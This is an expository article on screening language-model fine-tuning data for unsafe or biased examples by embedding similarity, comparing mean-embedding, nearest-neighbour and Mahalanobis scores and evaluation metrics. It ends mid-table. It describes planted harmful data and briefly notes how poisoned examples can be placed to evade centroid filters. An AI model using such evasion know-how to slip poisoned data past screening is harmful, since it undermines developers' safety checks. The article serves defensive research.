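# Flagging unsafe training examples by embedding similarity, and why semantic distance can miss them

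## The screening task and how success is measured

Developers use embedding-similarity screening to find unsafe examples in language model training data. A program turns each training example into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares it with the average embedding of a small reference set. The developer flags the training examples least similar to that average if the reference set holds trusted examples, or most similar if it holds known harmful or biased ones.

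### Why developers screen fine-tuning data

Most tests of the method concern fine-tuning, which further trains an existing model on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. In the usual supervised form, each training example pairs a prompt with the response the developer wants. According to OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, a dataset needs at least 10 such examples, and improvements appear with 50 to 100. In *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for tracing model behaviour to training data, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than 100 planted bad examples can make a model less safe.

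Companies that fine-tune models for customers have the clearest reason to screen training data for unsafe examples. *Surgery* (2026), a paper on defending such services, describes a customer uploading a dataset, some of which may be harmful, to a provider that trains a model on it, hosts the result, and is responsible for the model's outputs. Microsoft promoted its fine-tuning service in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), while OpenAI will restrict the creation of self-serve fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027.

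Developers who assemble their own data screen it as well. The team behind the Apertus language model wanted an automated classifier to label its whole instruction dataset. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that volunteers first labelled a representative subset by hand so that the team could compare and calibrate candidate classifiers. Every screening method extends a small number of hand labels to a much larger set of unlabelled examples.

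### Embeddings, reference sets and rival detectors

An embedding model arranges its numbers so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow from the origin, and the usual measure of closeness, cosine similarity, depends only on the angle between two arrows:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, and the denominator is the product of the arrows' lengths. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and both arrows have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. The arrow (−4, 3) is at a right angle to a and scores 0. The arrow (6, 8) scores 1 with a because it points the same way and length does not affect the score. Scores run from −1 to 1. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

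An embedding can come from a model built for the purpose or from inside a language model. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector for each token, called a hidden state. In most current models, only the last token's hidden state draws on the whole text, so it is a natural choice for the text's embedding. Jiao and colleagues' Rep-Sim method computes the cosine similarity between the final-layer hidden states of the last tokens in a training example and a reference example.

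Papers also call the reference set a validation set or a target set. It can be very small; Jiao and colleagues use an unsafe reference of 10 or 30 examples. Unsafe examples are also easy to find, and *Surgery* assumes that any provider can collect harmful prompts with harmful responses from public datasets. The same paper treats the harmful and benign samples in a customer's upload as inseparable, whereas screening assumes that they can be at least partly separated.

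Two other kinds of detector serve as baselines throughout the literature. One is a moderation classifier, such as WildGuard or Llama Guard, which is trained to label text as safe or unsafe. It needs no reference set, and its score is the probability it assigns to "unsafe". *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* argues that such classifiers are costly to train and limited to predefined categories.

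Data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. They take the training examples, a reference set that exhibits the behaviour, and the model's parameters, and return one number per training example. Papers differ on whether embedding similarity counts as data attribution. Jiao and colleagues class Rep-Sim as a "non-attribution baseline" because it doesn't estimate any effect on the model, whereas *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* counts comparisons of hidden states as data attribution. The stricter usage seems better because how close two texts are is a different quantity from how much one of them changed a model, even if the two are often correlated.

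### The planted-data experiment

Nobody has a complete list of the unsafe examples in a real training set, so researchers plant known ones in a dataset. Jiao and colleagues start with 10,000 ordinary conversations from a public dataset called UltraChat. They mix in unsafe examples from one source at a time, either 97 from ToxicChat, 66 from XSTest-response or 70 from JailbreakBench. They hold back other unsafe examples from the same source to use as the reference set. Each method scores every training example against every reference example. The researchers average each training example's scores and sort the dataset by that average. A good method puts the planted examples at the top.

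A harder version of the test adds refusal examples, which pair a harmful request with a safe answer. These count as safe, so flagging one is an error.

The simplest measure is a count of the planted examples near the top of the ranking. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), which mixes harmful data into a fine-tuning set in a similar way, reports the share of planted examples among the top 10, 50, 100 and 250. It also uses an unsafe reference, a prompt that draws a harmful response from the fine-tuned model.

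Planting harmful examples gives the researcher an exact answer key, but the planted examples usually come from a different source than the ordinary ones, and may differ from them in length, tone or subject as well as in harm. A score can then rank the planted examples highly because of their source rather than their harm. Jiao and colleagues make this easier still by setting aside some examples from the planted source as the reference set, which therefore shares the same quirks. A real dataset may also contain harmful material that resembles neither the reference set nor anything a researcher thought to plant.

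*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, examines a harmful behaviour that nobody planted. The behaviour arose when developers trained OLMo 2, an openly released model, on preference data. There is no list of the examples responsible, so the test is to delete the top-ranked examples, retrain the model and count its harmful responses.

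### Precision, recall and the base rate

Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples, of which 100 are bad. A detector flags 90 of the bad ones, so its recall, the share of bad examples it catches, is 90%. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 good examples, a false positive rate of 5%. Only 90 of the 585 flagged examples are bad, so its precision, the share of flagged examples that are bad, is about 15%.

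Neither error rate looks alarming. The trouble is the base rate, the share of bad examples in the data. With recall fixed at 90% and the false positive rate at 5%, precision depends on nothing else:

| Bad examples in 10,000 | Bad examples flagged | Good examples flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

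In the experiments of Jiao and colleagues the planted share is always below 1%, so even the 100-in-10,000 case is slightly generous.

Precision and recall both require a cut-off, a score beyond which the developer flags an example. To judge a whole ranking, researchers can plot recall against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves from one end of the ranking to the other. This gives the ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a random bad example ranks above a random good one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0.5 for random rankings.

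For a detector with one fixed cut-off, the AUROC is (1 + recall − false positive rate)/2, a formula that *As easy as APC* (2021) gives in an appendix. In the example, it is (1 + 0.90 − 0.05)/2 = 0.925. That would count as a very good score in most papers, yet 85% of the examples the detector flags are safe. The formula doesn't include the base rate, so every row of the table has the same AUROC.

The AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall. *Resolving power* (2023) describes it as the average precision over all levels of recall. A random ranking has an AUPRC about equal to the share of bad examples in the data, which is 0.01 here. An AUPRC of 0.5 would therefore be fifty times the chance level in this dataset, even though 0.5 is the chance level for AUROC.

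The exact relation between the two is worth having. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that

$$\text{AUROC}=1-\mathbb{E}_t\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right]$$

$$\text{AUPRC}=1-P(\text{good})\;\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score}>t)}\right]$$

Here t runs over the scores of the bad examples, FPR(t) is the share of good examples that score above t, and P(score > t) is the share of all examples that score above t. AUROC gives equal weight to every case where a good example outranks a bad one. AUPRC divides by P(score > t), which is small near the top of the ranking, so mistakes there lower it far more.

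Two invented detectors show how far apart the measures can drift on the same 10,000 examples:

- Detector A ranks 495 good examples first, then all 100 bad ones, then the other 9,405 good ones.
- Detector B ranks 95 bad examples first, then all 9,900 good ones, then the last 5 bad ones.

Both have an AUROC of exactly 0.95. The AUPRC is about 0.09 for A and about 0.95 for B.

Which detector is better depends on how the developer uses it. A suits a developer who has data to spare, deletes whatever the detector flags, and cannot tolerate a single bad example. Deleting A's top 595 examples, about 6% of the data, removes every bad one, whereas doing the same with B would require deleting the whole dataset. B suits a developer who pays people to read the flagged examples, since the first 95 they read are all bad.

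This is close to what McDermott and colleagues advise, which is to use AUPRC where false alarms are the worse error and AUROC where misses are. They reject the popular rule that AUPRC is the better measure when bad examples are rare. They found that rule in 424 papers, 167 of which cited no source for it. *As easy as APC* contains a mild version of the rule. The choice between AUROC and AUPRC doesn't affect how two detectors rank when one detector's curve lies on or above the other's along its whole length.

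Jiao and colleagues and *Where Did It Go Wrong?* both report AUPRC, so their comparisons favour methods that rank planted examples at the very top. Small gaps in AUPRC deserve little weight. According to *Resolving power*, estimates of the precision-recall curve are imprecise when samples are small and bad examples are rare. With 66 planted examples, each one can contribute up to 0.015 to the AUPRC, so ranking a few of them higher or lower by chance can change the second decimal.

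### Unusual, harmful and damaging examples

The word "bad" has so far covered several different properties.

An example is unusual if it differs from the rest of the data or from a trusted sample. Unusual examples can be harmless, such as a Portuguese recipe among English billing questions. A score based on a clean reference measures how unusual an example is, so it flags anything far from the trusted examples, regardless of why it differs.

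An example has harmful content if a reader would object to the text itself, say because it explains how to hurt someone. A reader can judge this from the text alone, without considering any model trained on it. Moderation classifiers are designed to detect harmful content directly. A score based on an unsafe reference set measures how closely an example resembles those in the set, so it is least informative about kinds of harm that the set lacks.

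An example is damaging if training on it makes the resulting model behave worse. Whether it does depends on the text, the model, and the rest of the training data. The direct test is to train with and without the example and compare the results. Jiao and colleagues say this takes too much computation to be practical for language models, and note that even approximate versions take hundreds of training runs. Data attribution methods try to estimate the example's effect with less computation.

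These properties need not occur together. A refusal example looks much like unsafe data because it opens with a harmful request, but it teaches the model to decline. The definitions also allow the opposite case, a text that no reader would object to but that makes the model worse.

Planted-data experiments label examples by their content rather than by their effect on the model. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* connects the two by calling the harmful data "intuitively influential" in producing the harmful response. This is plausible for examples in which the assistant goes along with a dangerous request, but it is an assumption. A high AUPRC in such an experiment means that a score finds the planted content. Measuring how much the model improves once that content is removed requires retraining.

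Microsoft's fine-tuning service for the GPT-4 and GPT-4o models checks the training data and the trained model separately. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the service first checks the uploaded data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the job fails if anything exceeds a set severity. After training, the service runs simulated conversations with the model and blocks deployment if harmful responses are too frequent. Data can therefore pass the first check and still produce a model that Microsoft will not deploy. The sample notice for that case lists the categories of harm and includes a request to review the training data, but it doesn't identify specific examples.

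## How an example is scored against an average embedding

The mean-embedding score usually appears in papers as a baseline for something more elaborate. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, compare it with a method of their own. The procedure is short:

1. Embed each example in the reference set and scale the embedding to length 1.
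2. Average the reference embeddings, entry by entry.
3. Embed each training example in the same way and compute its cosine similarity with that average.
4. Sort the training examples by score. Flag the lowest if the reference set is clean, or the highest if it is unsafe.

In symbols, let the reference embeddings be r₁ to rₙ and the training embedding x, all of length 1. Then the average m and the score s are

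$$m=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i,\qquad s(x)=\frac{x\cdot m}{\lVert m\rVert}$$

Pan and colleagues use an unsafe reference made of biased examples, so they flag the highest scores.

### Choosing the text

A fine-tuning example has a prompt and a response, and the developer must decide whether to embed the prompt, the response, or both. If the developer embeds only the prompt, a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request get the same score. Embedding only the response removes context that some responses need. In the gender-bias data of Pan and colleagues, for example, the prompt is a person's biography and the response is a single occupation, so "nurse" is correct for some biographies and biased for others. Embedding both keeps the context, but the one-word response is then a small part of a long text.

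Preference data needs a different arrangement because each example holds a prompt, two responses and a label for the one a person preferred. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, look for biased labels in such data. They concatenate the hidden states for the preferred and rejected responses, in that order. If the labeller had chosen the other response, the two halves would be swapped, so the vector depends on the label as well as the text.

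The developer also has to reduce a language model's token vectors to one vector per text. Jiao and colleagues' Rep-Sim uses the last token's vector. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026), a filter for harmful prompts, averages the vectors of all the tokens and scales the result to length 1. It also puts the label "query:" in front of every prompt, following the embedding model's guidelines. Either approach can work, as long as the developer treats the reference set and the training data the same way.

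### A clean reference and an unsafe reference make different detectors

The arithmetic is the same for both kinds of reference set, but the assumptions differ. A clean reference works if acceptable examples lie near its average and bad ones don't, while an unsafe reference works if bad examples lie near its average and acceptable ones don't. Neither assumption implies the other. For example, the Portuguese recipe among English billing questions is far from both a clean reference made of billing questions and an unsafe reference made of weapons instructions, so only the detector with the clean reference flags it.

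Pan and colleagues suggest collecting unsafe examples from user reports or by inspecting a small part of the training data. For their tests on harmful conversations, they ran the Llama Guard classifier over more than 40,000 training examples, which gave them fewer than 200 candidates that people then checked by hand. For gender bias, they used 50 biased answers that the model had generated.

Min and colleagues use clean reference sets. To look for labellers who favour long answers, they use the 2,629 of 6,121 held-out preference pairs in which the preferred response is shorter. To look for labellers who favour flattery, they use 171 pairs in which the preferred response is less sycophantic, according to ratings by two language models. Each set is clean only with respect to one bias, so the pairs with shorter preferred responses might contain plenty of flattery.

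A developer who has both a clean set and an unsafe set can score an example by subtracting its similarity to the clean average from its similarity to the unsafe average. The recipe then scores near zero and lands in the middle of the ranking. This is a different detector from one that uses a single average, and it needs both sets to represent their categories well.

### What the average discards

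Substituting the definition of m into the score gives

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{\lVert m\rVert}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x\cdot r_i$$

Since all the vectors have length 1, each x·rᵢ is the cosine similarity between the training example and one member of the reference set. The sum divided by n is the average of those similarities. The remaining factor, 1/‖m‖, is the same for every training example, so ranking by similarity to the mean gives the same order as ranking by average similarity to the members.

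Jiao and colleagues average Rep-Sim scores over the reference set, which gives the same ranking as a mean-embedding score computed on hidden states scaled to length 1. Without the scaling, longer reference vectors would count for more in the mean embedding, and the two rankings could differ.

One drawback is that the ranking depends only on the direction of the mean, so a reference set with two clusters can give the same scores as a set with one. Suppose half the members of a clean reference set concern cooking and lie at (1, 0), while the other half concern tax and lie at (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5). If all the members of another set lie at (0.71, 0.71), its mean has the same direction, so each training example gets the same score from either set.

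One training example is clean and lies at (1, 0), in the middle of the cooking cluster. Another is a stray at (0.8, 0.6), where the reference set has no members.

- The clean example scores (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5)/0.71 = 0.71.
- The stray scores (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5)/0.71 = 0.99.

The tax examples also score 0.71, so the stray example scores higher than every clean example and looks more normal. A developer who deletes examples starting from the lowest score would remove every clean example before reaching the stray one.

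The same geometry produces false alarms when the reference is an average of unsafe examples. If the clusters are two kinds of harm, a harmless example between them scores 0.99 and ranks above every harmful example that matches either cluster.

Clusters at a right angle are an extreme case. If the cosine similarity between the clusters were 0.6 instead of 0, clean examples would score 0.89, and an example halfway between the clusters would still score 1. The halfway example would still wrongly score higher than the clean ones, but by much less. The problem is worst when the reference set covers many unrelated subjects, as a developer would want a clean reference set to do for a general-purpose dataset.

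### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour score compares each training example with the closest members of the reference set instead of the set's average. In the two-cluster case, the clean example has a similarity of 1.0 with its nearest reference member and the stray has 0.8, so the clean example correctly ranks above the stray.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, developed the version that later papers cite. Their task was to spot images unlike those on which a classifier had trained, which makes the training images a clean reference. The score is the distance to the k-th closest member:

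$$d_k(x)=\lVert x-r_{(k)}\rVert$$

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between x and r is 2 − 2cos(x, r), so the closest member by distance is also the most similar by cosine. The clean example is at distance 0 and the stray is at distance 0.63.

Sun and colleagues found that, with the detector set to accept 95% of familiar images, scaling the vectors to length 1 reduced the share of unfamiliar images it accepted by 61 percentage points. They explain that familiar images tend to have longer vectors, so the unscaled distances between them can be large even when their vectors point in similar directions.

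Choosing k is difficult. With k = 1, a single bad example in an otherwise clean reference makes everything similar to it look normal. A larger k guards against this but makes legitimate subjects with fewer than k examples look abnormal. Sun and colleagues used values from 50 to 1,000 with full image training sets. Min and colleagues tried seven values between 1 and 100 and chose those that best detected the planted labels, which were 5 for length bias and 10 for sycophancy. They chose the best of the model's 32 layers in the same way. A developer screening unlabelled data has no such labels to guide these choices.

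### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance keeps the average but takes account of how the reference set spreads around it:

$$d_M(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Here μ is the mean of the reference set and Σ is its covariance matrix, which describes how much the embeddings vary in each direction and how those variations are related. Each deviation is measured in units of the standard deviation in that direction, so a deviation of a given size counts more where the reference examples differ less.

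Applying this to the two clusters requires some spread within each cluster. Suppose the members scatter slightly, with a variance of 0.01 in every direction. Along the line that joins the clusters, the total variance is 0.51, and across that line it is only 0.01. The clean example lies on the line and the stray lies off it:

| Score | Clean example (1, 0) | Stray example (0.8, 0.6) | Looks more normal |
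|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the mean | 0.71 | 0.99 | Stray |
| Cosine similarity to the nearest member | 1.00 | 0.80 | Clean |
| Mahalanobis distance (lower is more normal) | 0.99 | 2.84 | Clean |

The repair is only partial, because the formula still scores the empty centre as most normal. An unscaled hidden state at (0.5, 0.5) would get a distance of zero even though no reference example is near it.

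*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) introduced the score for neural-network features and handled clusters more directly. Lee and colleagues worked with image classifiers, whose training data has class labels. They computed one mean per class and a single covariance matrix for all classes, and scored each image by its distance to the closest class. Fine-tuning data rarely has such labels. Min and colleagues use one mean and one covariance matrix for the whole clean reference.

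The best results from the original image paper also depend on additions that text screening usually lacks. In a test with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the plain distance caught 54.5% of them while accepting 95% of the familiar ones. Lee and colleagues raised this to 96.4% by adding a small calculated disturbance to each image and combining the scores from several layers.

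The main difficulty with a small reference set is the inverse, Σ⁻¹. A covariance matrix estimated from n examples describes variation in at most n − 1 directions, so it has no inverse if the embedding has more than n − 1 entries. Thirty examples are far too few for an embedding with 384 entries. Min and colleagues join two hidden states from Llama-3-8B, each with 4,096 entries, into vectors with 8,192, and their reference sets have 171 and 2,629 examples. The formula in their appendix uses an ordinary inverse, which doesn't exist for either set, so the code presumably uses a substitute such as a pseudo-inverse or a small constant added to the diagonal. The choice can change the ranking considerably, because it sets the weight of every direction in which the reference examples don't vary.

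Sun and colleagues make a related complaint about numerical instability. They also tested whether image features follow the bell-shaped distribution that justifies the Mahalanobis formula, and found that the features do not. In their comparison on a standard image dataset, the nearest-neighbour score missed 29% of unfamiliar images on average and Mahalanobis distance missed 38%. However, Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five collections of unfamiliar images and much worse on the other two. This evidence, which comes only from images, does not show that either score is a safe default.

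### Earlier filters against poisoned data

Filtering by distance from an average predates the use of language-model embeddings. It comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker adds training examples to damage a model. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt et al., 2017) analyses two such filters for data with two classes. The "sphere" defence removes every example too far from the average, or centroid, of its class. The "slab" defence measures distance only along the line between the two centroids. Steinhardt and colleagues set the cut-offs so that each filter removes 30% of the data.

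The sphere defence is closely related to the mean-embedding score. If x has length 1, then

$$\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2=1+\lVert\mu\rVert^2-2\,x\cdot\mu$$

Only the last term differs between examples, so the examples farthest from a centroid have the lowest cosine similarity to it. With unit-length embeddings, the sphere defence is a mean-embedding filter with one average per class.

Whether the reference is clean depends on where the centroids come from. Steinhardt and colleagues first assume that the defender knows the true centroids, then consider centroids estimated from a mix of clean and poisoned data, which an attacker can shift to change what the filter removes. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) computes the centroids from a separate initial set that the attacker cannot alter, so its reference is effectively clean. The danger also depends on how much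 of the data is bad. If 1% of a dataset is bad, those examples can move the average of unit-length vectors by at most 0.02.

Tran and colleagues (2018) instead used "spectral signatures" to look for poisoned examples along the directions in which a model's internal features vary most. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) groups this method with the centroid filters because both work only if poisoned examples lie far from clean ones. According to that paper, attackers can defeat these methods by placing poisoned examples near one another or by optimising them to evade detection.

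The sphere and slab defences had trouble with text from the start. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020), which does not consider either defence viable, notes that Steinhardt and colleagues themselves presented a case, based on the IMDB dataset of film reviews, in which both fail.

### Where to draw the line

To turn a ranking into a filter, the developer has to pick a cut-off. A common rule is to flag anything more than three standard deviations from the mean. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to embeddings to measure the share of outliers in a dataset, which is one of 24 inputs it uses to predict how well a fine-tuning run will go before the run starts. Its reference set is the training dataset itself, not a set of examples chosen as clean or unsafe.

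An example with embedding e is an outlier if

$$\lVert e-\mu\rVert>3\sigma,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert e_j-\mu\rVert^2$$

where μ is the mean of all N embeddings. This σ is the root-mean-square distance from the mean.

For embeddings of length 1, the rule often cannot flag anything at all. Expanding the square in the definition of σ gives

$$\sigma^2=1-2\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu\rVert^2=1-\lVert\mu\rVert^2$$

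The unit-length vector farthest from μ points in exactly the opposite direction, at a distance of 1 + ‖μ‖. For even this vector to be an outlier,

$$1+\lVert\mu\rVert>3\sqrt{1-\lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

Squaring both sides and dividing by 1 + ‖μ‖ gives 1 + ‖μ‖ > 9(1 − ‖μ‖), which simplifies to ‖μ‖ > 0.8. If the mean's length is 0.8 or less, no text can be an outlier. In the two-cluster example the mean has length 0.71, so the cut-off is a distance of 2.12. No text can be that far from the mean, because no two points on or inside a circle of radius 1 are more than 2 apart.

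The squared length of the mean equals the average cosine similarity over all pairs in the set, including each example paired with itself. The condition therefore requires an average similarity above 0.64. The average might be that high if the dataset is narrow or the embedding model gives most texts similar vectors, but probably not if the dataset is varied and the model spreads texts widely.

Even above 0.8, the cut-off depends heavily on the length of the mean. By the same algebra, an example is an outlier only if its cosine similarity with the mean is below (5‖μ‖² − 4)/‖μ‖:

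| Length of the mean | Average similarity between pairs | An example is an outlier if its similarity to the mean is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.64 | −1 (impossible) |
| 0.85 | 0.72 | −0.46 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The algebra is the same if μ and σ come from a separate clean reference instead of the dataset itself.

The rule also limits outliers to fewer than one in nine examples in the dataset that supplied μ and σ, whatever the lengths of the embeddings, because each outlier contributes more than 9σ² to a sum that totals Nσ². Luo and colleagues report an outlier share of 0.81 for a run that failed and a median of 0.41 for successful runs, which the formula above can't produce. The list of symbols in their appendix instead defines σ as the standard deviation of the distances from the mean. These distances are often similar, which makes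 σ small. If they average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3 and nearly every example counts as an outlier. If Luo and colleagues used this definition, their ratio may help predict whether a run will succeed, but it doesn't measure the share of unusual examples.

A percentile is a safer way to set a cut-off. Sun and colleagues choose the distance that 95% of familiar images pass, which requires no unfamiliar examples. Similarly, with a clean reference, the cut-off can be set at the fifth percentile of scores for held-out clean examples. This fixes the false positive rate at about 5% but does not determine recall. With an unsafe reference, a cut-off that catches 90% of held-out unsafe examples fixes recall for that kind of harm, but the number of false alarms remains unknown. The held-out examples must not be in the reference set, because each would then be its own nearest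 neighbour at distance zero, making the cut-off too strict for a clean reference.

The simplest option is to flag the K most suspicious examples. Pan and colleagues remove the top 100 before retraining. The gender-bias dataset has 150 planted examples, so even a perfect ranking would catch only 100 of them, a recall of 67%. K works well as a limit on how many examples human reviewers check, but using it for automatic deletion means guessing how many examples are bad.

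### Reference size, mismatch and cost

The error in an average embedding shrinks quickly as the reference set grows. For n unit-length embeddings drawn at random from a population whose mean has length ‖μ‖, the expected squared error of the sample mean is (1 − ‖μ‖²)/n. If ‖μ‖ is 0.7, the typical error is 0.23 with 10 examples, 0.13 with 30 and 0.07 with 100. A few dozen examples may therefore be enough for the mean-embedding score, if they represent the population.

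A nearest-neighbour score needs more examples, because each legitimate subject must have at least k members of its own. Sun and colleagues found that when they used a random 1% of their largest image dataset instead of all of it, the share of unfamiliar images missed rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%. But that sample still had about 10,000 images, around 10 for each of 1,000 classes, so the result doesn't show that 30 examples would be enough.

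Direct evidence on reference size for unsafe text comes from gradient similarity, which compares the parameter changes that examples would cause. Pan and colleagues varied the size of the unsafe reference set and found that detection improved as it grew, with 20 examples enough to beat Llama Guard and WildGuard on data from ToxicChat. They attribute the improvement to larger sets covering more kinds of harm. Their score combines the whole reference set into one vector, as a mean embedding does, so a larger set could also help mean embeddings, but they did not test this.

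A mismatch between the reference set and the training data is harder to fix than a small reference set. Suppose a clean reference set comes from formal documents and the training data consists of chat messages. If the difference in style lowers every training example's score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but a percentile cut-off meant to flag 5% of good examples will flag far more. If only some of the training data is chat, the chat messages fall to the bottom of the ranking and the developer flags them for their style.

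Min and colleagues measured how a mismatched reference set affects influence functions, a data attribution method. The AUROC was 0.620 when the clean reference came from a different preference dataset. With matching references, it was 0.800 for length bias and 0.711 for sycophancy. Embeddings could respond differently, but embeddings of unfamiliar text have no obvious protection against a mismatch.

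Computing time is rarely an obstacle for fine-tuning datasets. Embedding the texts takes most of it. Luo and colleagues use a model with 22 million parameters that produces 384 numbers per text, and they estimate that even a model with 335 million parameters would process 10,000 examples in a few minutes on a graphics processor. Comparing 10,000 of the 384-number embeddings with one average takes about 4 million multiplications. Comparing them with 30 reference members takes 30 times as many, and Mahalanobis distance takes 384 times as many because of the covariance matrix, but none of these comparisons takes a noticeable amount of time on a modern machine.

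Moderation classifiers take longer per example. Ahmed and colleagues report 37.6 milliseconds per prompt for their filter, which feeds embeddings from a 33-million-parameter model to a small trained classifier, and 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2. At those speeds, checking 10,000 examples one at a time would take about 6 minutes with the embedding filter and 43 minutes with Llama Guard 2. A million examples would take about 10 hours and 3 days, respectively.

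## Results on planted gender bias and biased preference labels

If a training set repeatedly labels biographies of women doctors with the occupation "nurse", a model can learn to assume that women in medicine are nurses. A moderation classifier has nothing to flag in these examples, because the biography and the label are each harmless text. An obvious alternative is to compare the examples with known cases. Pan and colleagues tested this with an unsafe reference, and Min and colleagues used a clean reference on a similar problem, in which ordinary pairs of chatbot responses carry the wrong preference label.

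### Female physicians labelled as nurses

Pan and colleagues took 10,000 biographies, each paired with the person's occupation, and added 150 biographies of female physicians, all labeled "nurse". They fine-tuned two openly released models, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, on this data and then tried to identify the 150 mislabeled biographies.

The mean-embedding baseline, Ada3, uses a set of biased model responses as its unsafe reference and flags the examples most similar to them. The rival score, gradient similarity, also uses an unsafe reference but compares parameter changes instead of embeddings.

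It is unclear which embedding model Ada3 uses. The name suggests OpenAI's third generation of embedding models, released in 2024, but a footnote links to OpenAI's 2022 announcement of the older text-embedding-ada-002. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to try both, and the rankings might differ.

| Score (unsafe reference) | Planted examples in the top 100 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 1.5 on average | 0.015 |
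| Ada3 | 50 | 0.089 |
| Gradient similarity, lower result | 61 | 0.474 |
| Gradient similarity, higher result | 67 | 0.530 |

Ada3 came last among the real methods, but half of the 100 biographies it ranked highest were planted, about 34 times the rate expected by chance. Someone checking at random would have to read about 3,400 biographies to find as many.

The similarity scores may reflect the subject of the planted examples more than their wrong labels. All 150 planted examples are about female physicians, and the biased responses in the reference set presumably are too. An embedding that captured only the subject would give the planted examples about the same scores as any correctly labelled examples about female physicians in the original 10,000. If there were 150 of those, a score that ignored the label would have a precision of about 50% at the top of the ranking.

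Checking where the correctly labelled female physicians rank would show whether Ada3 detects the wrong labels or only the subject of the biographies. If the correctly labelled examples are mixed in with the planted ones, it detects only the subject, and the developer needs another way to tell right labels from wrong ones. The ranking would still help a human reviewer, who could read the 100 biographies and correct the labels, but it would be much less useful for a program that deletes whatever it flags.

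### The reported AUPRC is too low

Ada3's AUPRC of 0.089 doesn't fit its precision of 0.50. Average precision, the usual way to compute AUPRC, takes the precision at the rank of each planted example and averages over all 150. With 50 planted examples in the top 100, the worst possible ranking puts them at ranks 51 to 100 and the other 100 at the very bottom of the dataset. Its average precision is

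$$\frac{1}{150}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{50}\frac{i}{50+i}+\sum_{j=1}^{100}\frac{50+j}{10{,}050+j}\right)\approx\frac{15.6+1.0}{150}\approx 0.11$$

This is the lowest average precision possible for a ranking with 50 hits in the top 100. A more typical ranking would score well above it. If the 50 hits were spread evenly through the top 100 and the other planted examples were scattered at random below, the average precision would be about 0.19.

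The choice of formula doesn't explain the difference. Pan and colleagues computed AUPRC with the scikit-learn library, which can also join the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines, but that lowers the minimum only to 0.109. Tied scores could explain it, because their order is arbitrary and the top 100 might include a lucky selection. Scores would almost never tie if whole biographies were embedded, but they would if only the one-word responses were, since every "nurse" would get the same score. An error in the table is also possible.

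The gradient similarity results pass the same check. With 61 and 67 hits, the lowest possible values are 0.17 and 0.21, far below the reported 0.474 and 0.530.

The discrepancy affects the paper's headline claim. The abstract reports an advantage of up to 44.1% in detecting gender bias, which is the difference between AUPRCs of 0.530 and 0.089. If Ada3's true AUPRC were 0.19, the advantage would be about 34 percentage points. In the top 100, where the figures have no such discrepancy, gradient similarity leads by 11 to 17 points. This smaller but still substantial lead is the safer estimate of how far the two methods differ.

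A version of the paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has a new title, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, and a new method that tries to remove the influence of neutral words from the vectors for both the training examples and the unsafe reference. The abstract describes significant improvements on gender bias but gives no figures, so Ada3's score can't be determined from it.

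### Retraining gave opposite results for two models

Pan and colleagues then removed each method's top 100 examples and retrained the models. They measured the gender gap, the difference in how a model treats men and women when it predicts occupations. After filtering with Ada3, the gap rose from 0.16 to 0.28 for Llama-3-8B and fell from 0.08 to 0.04 for Gemma-2-9B.

Their explanation for the poor result is that embedding similarity removes safe and unsafe examples together. This could well happen. Suppose the 50 safe examples in the top 100 were all female physicians with the correct label. These are the very examples that would teach a model not to call such women nurses. The effect of removing them depends on how many the dataset contains:

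| Correctly labelled female physicians | Share labelled "nurse" before filtering | Share labelled "nurse" after filtering |
|---|---|---|
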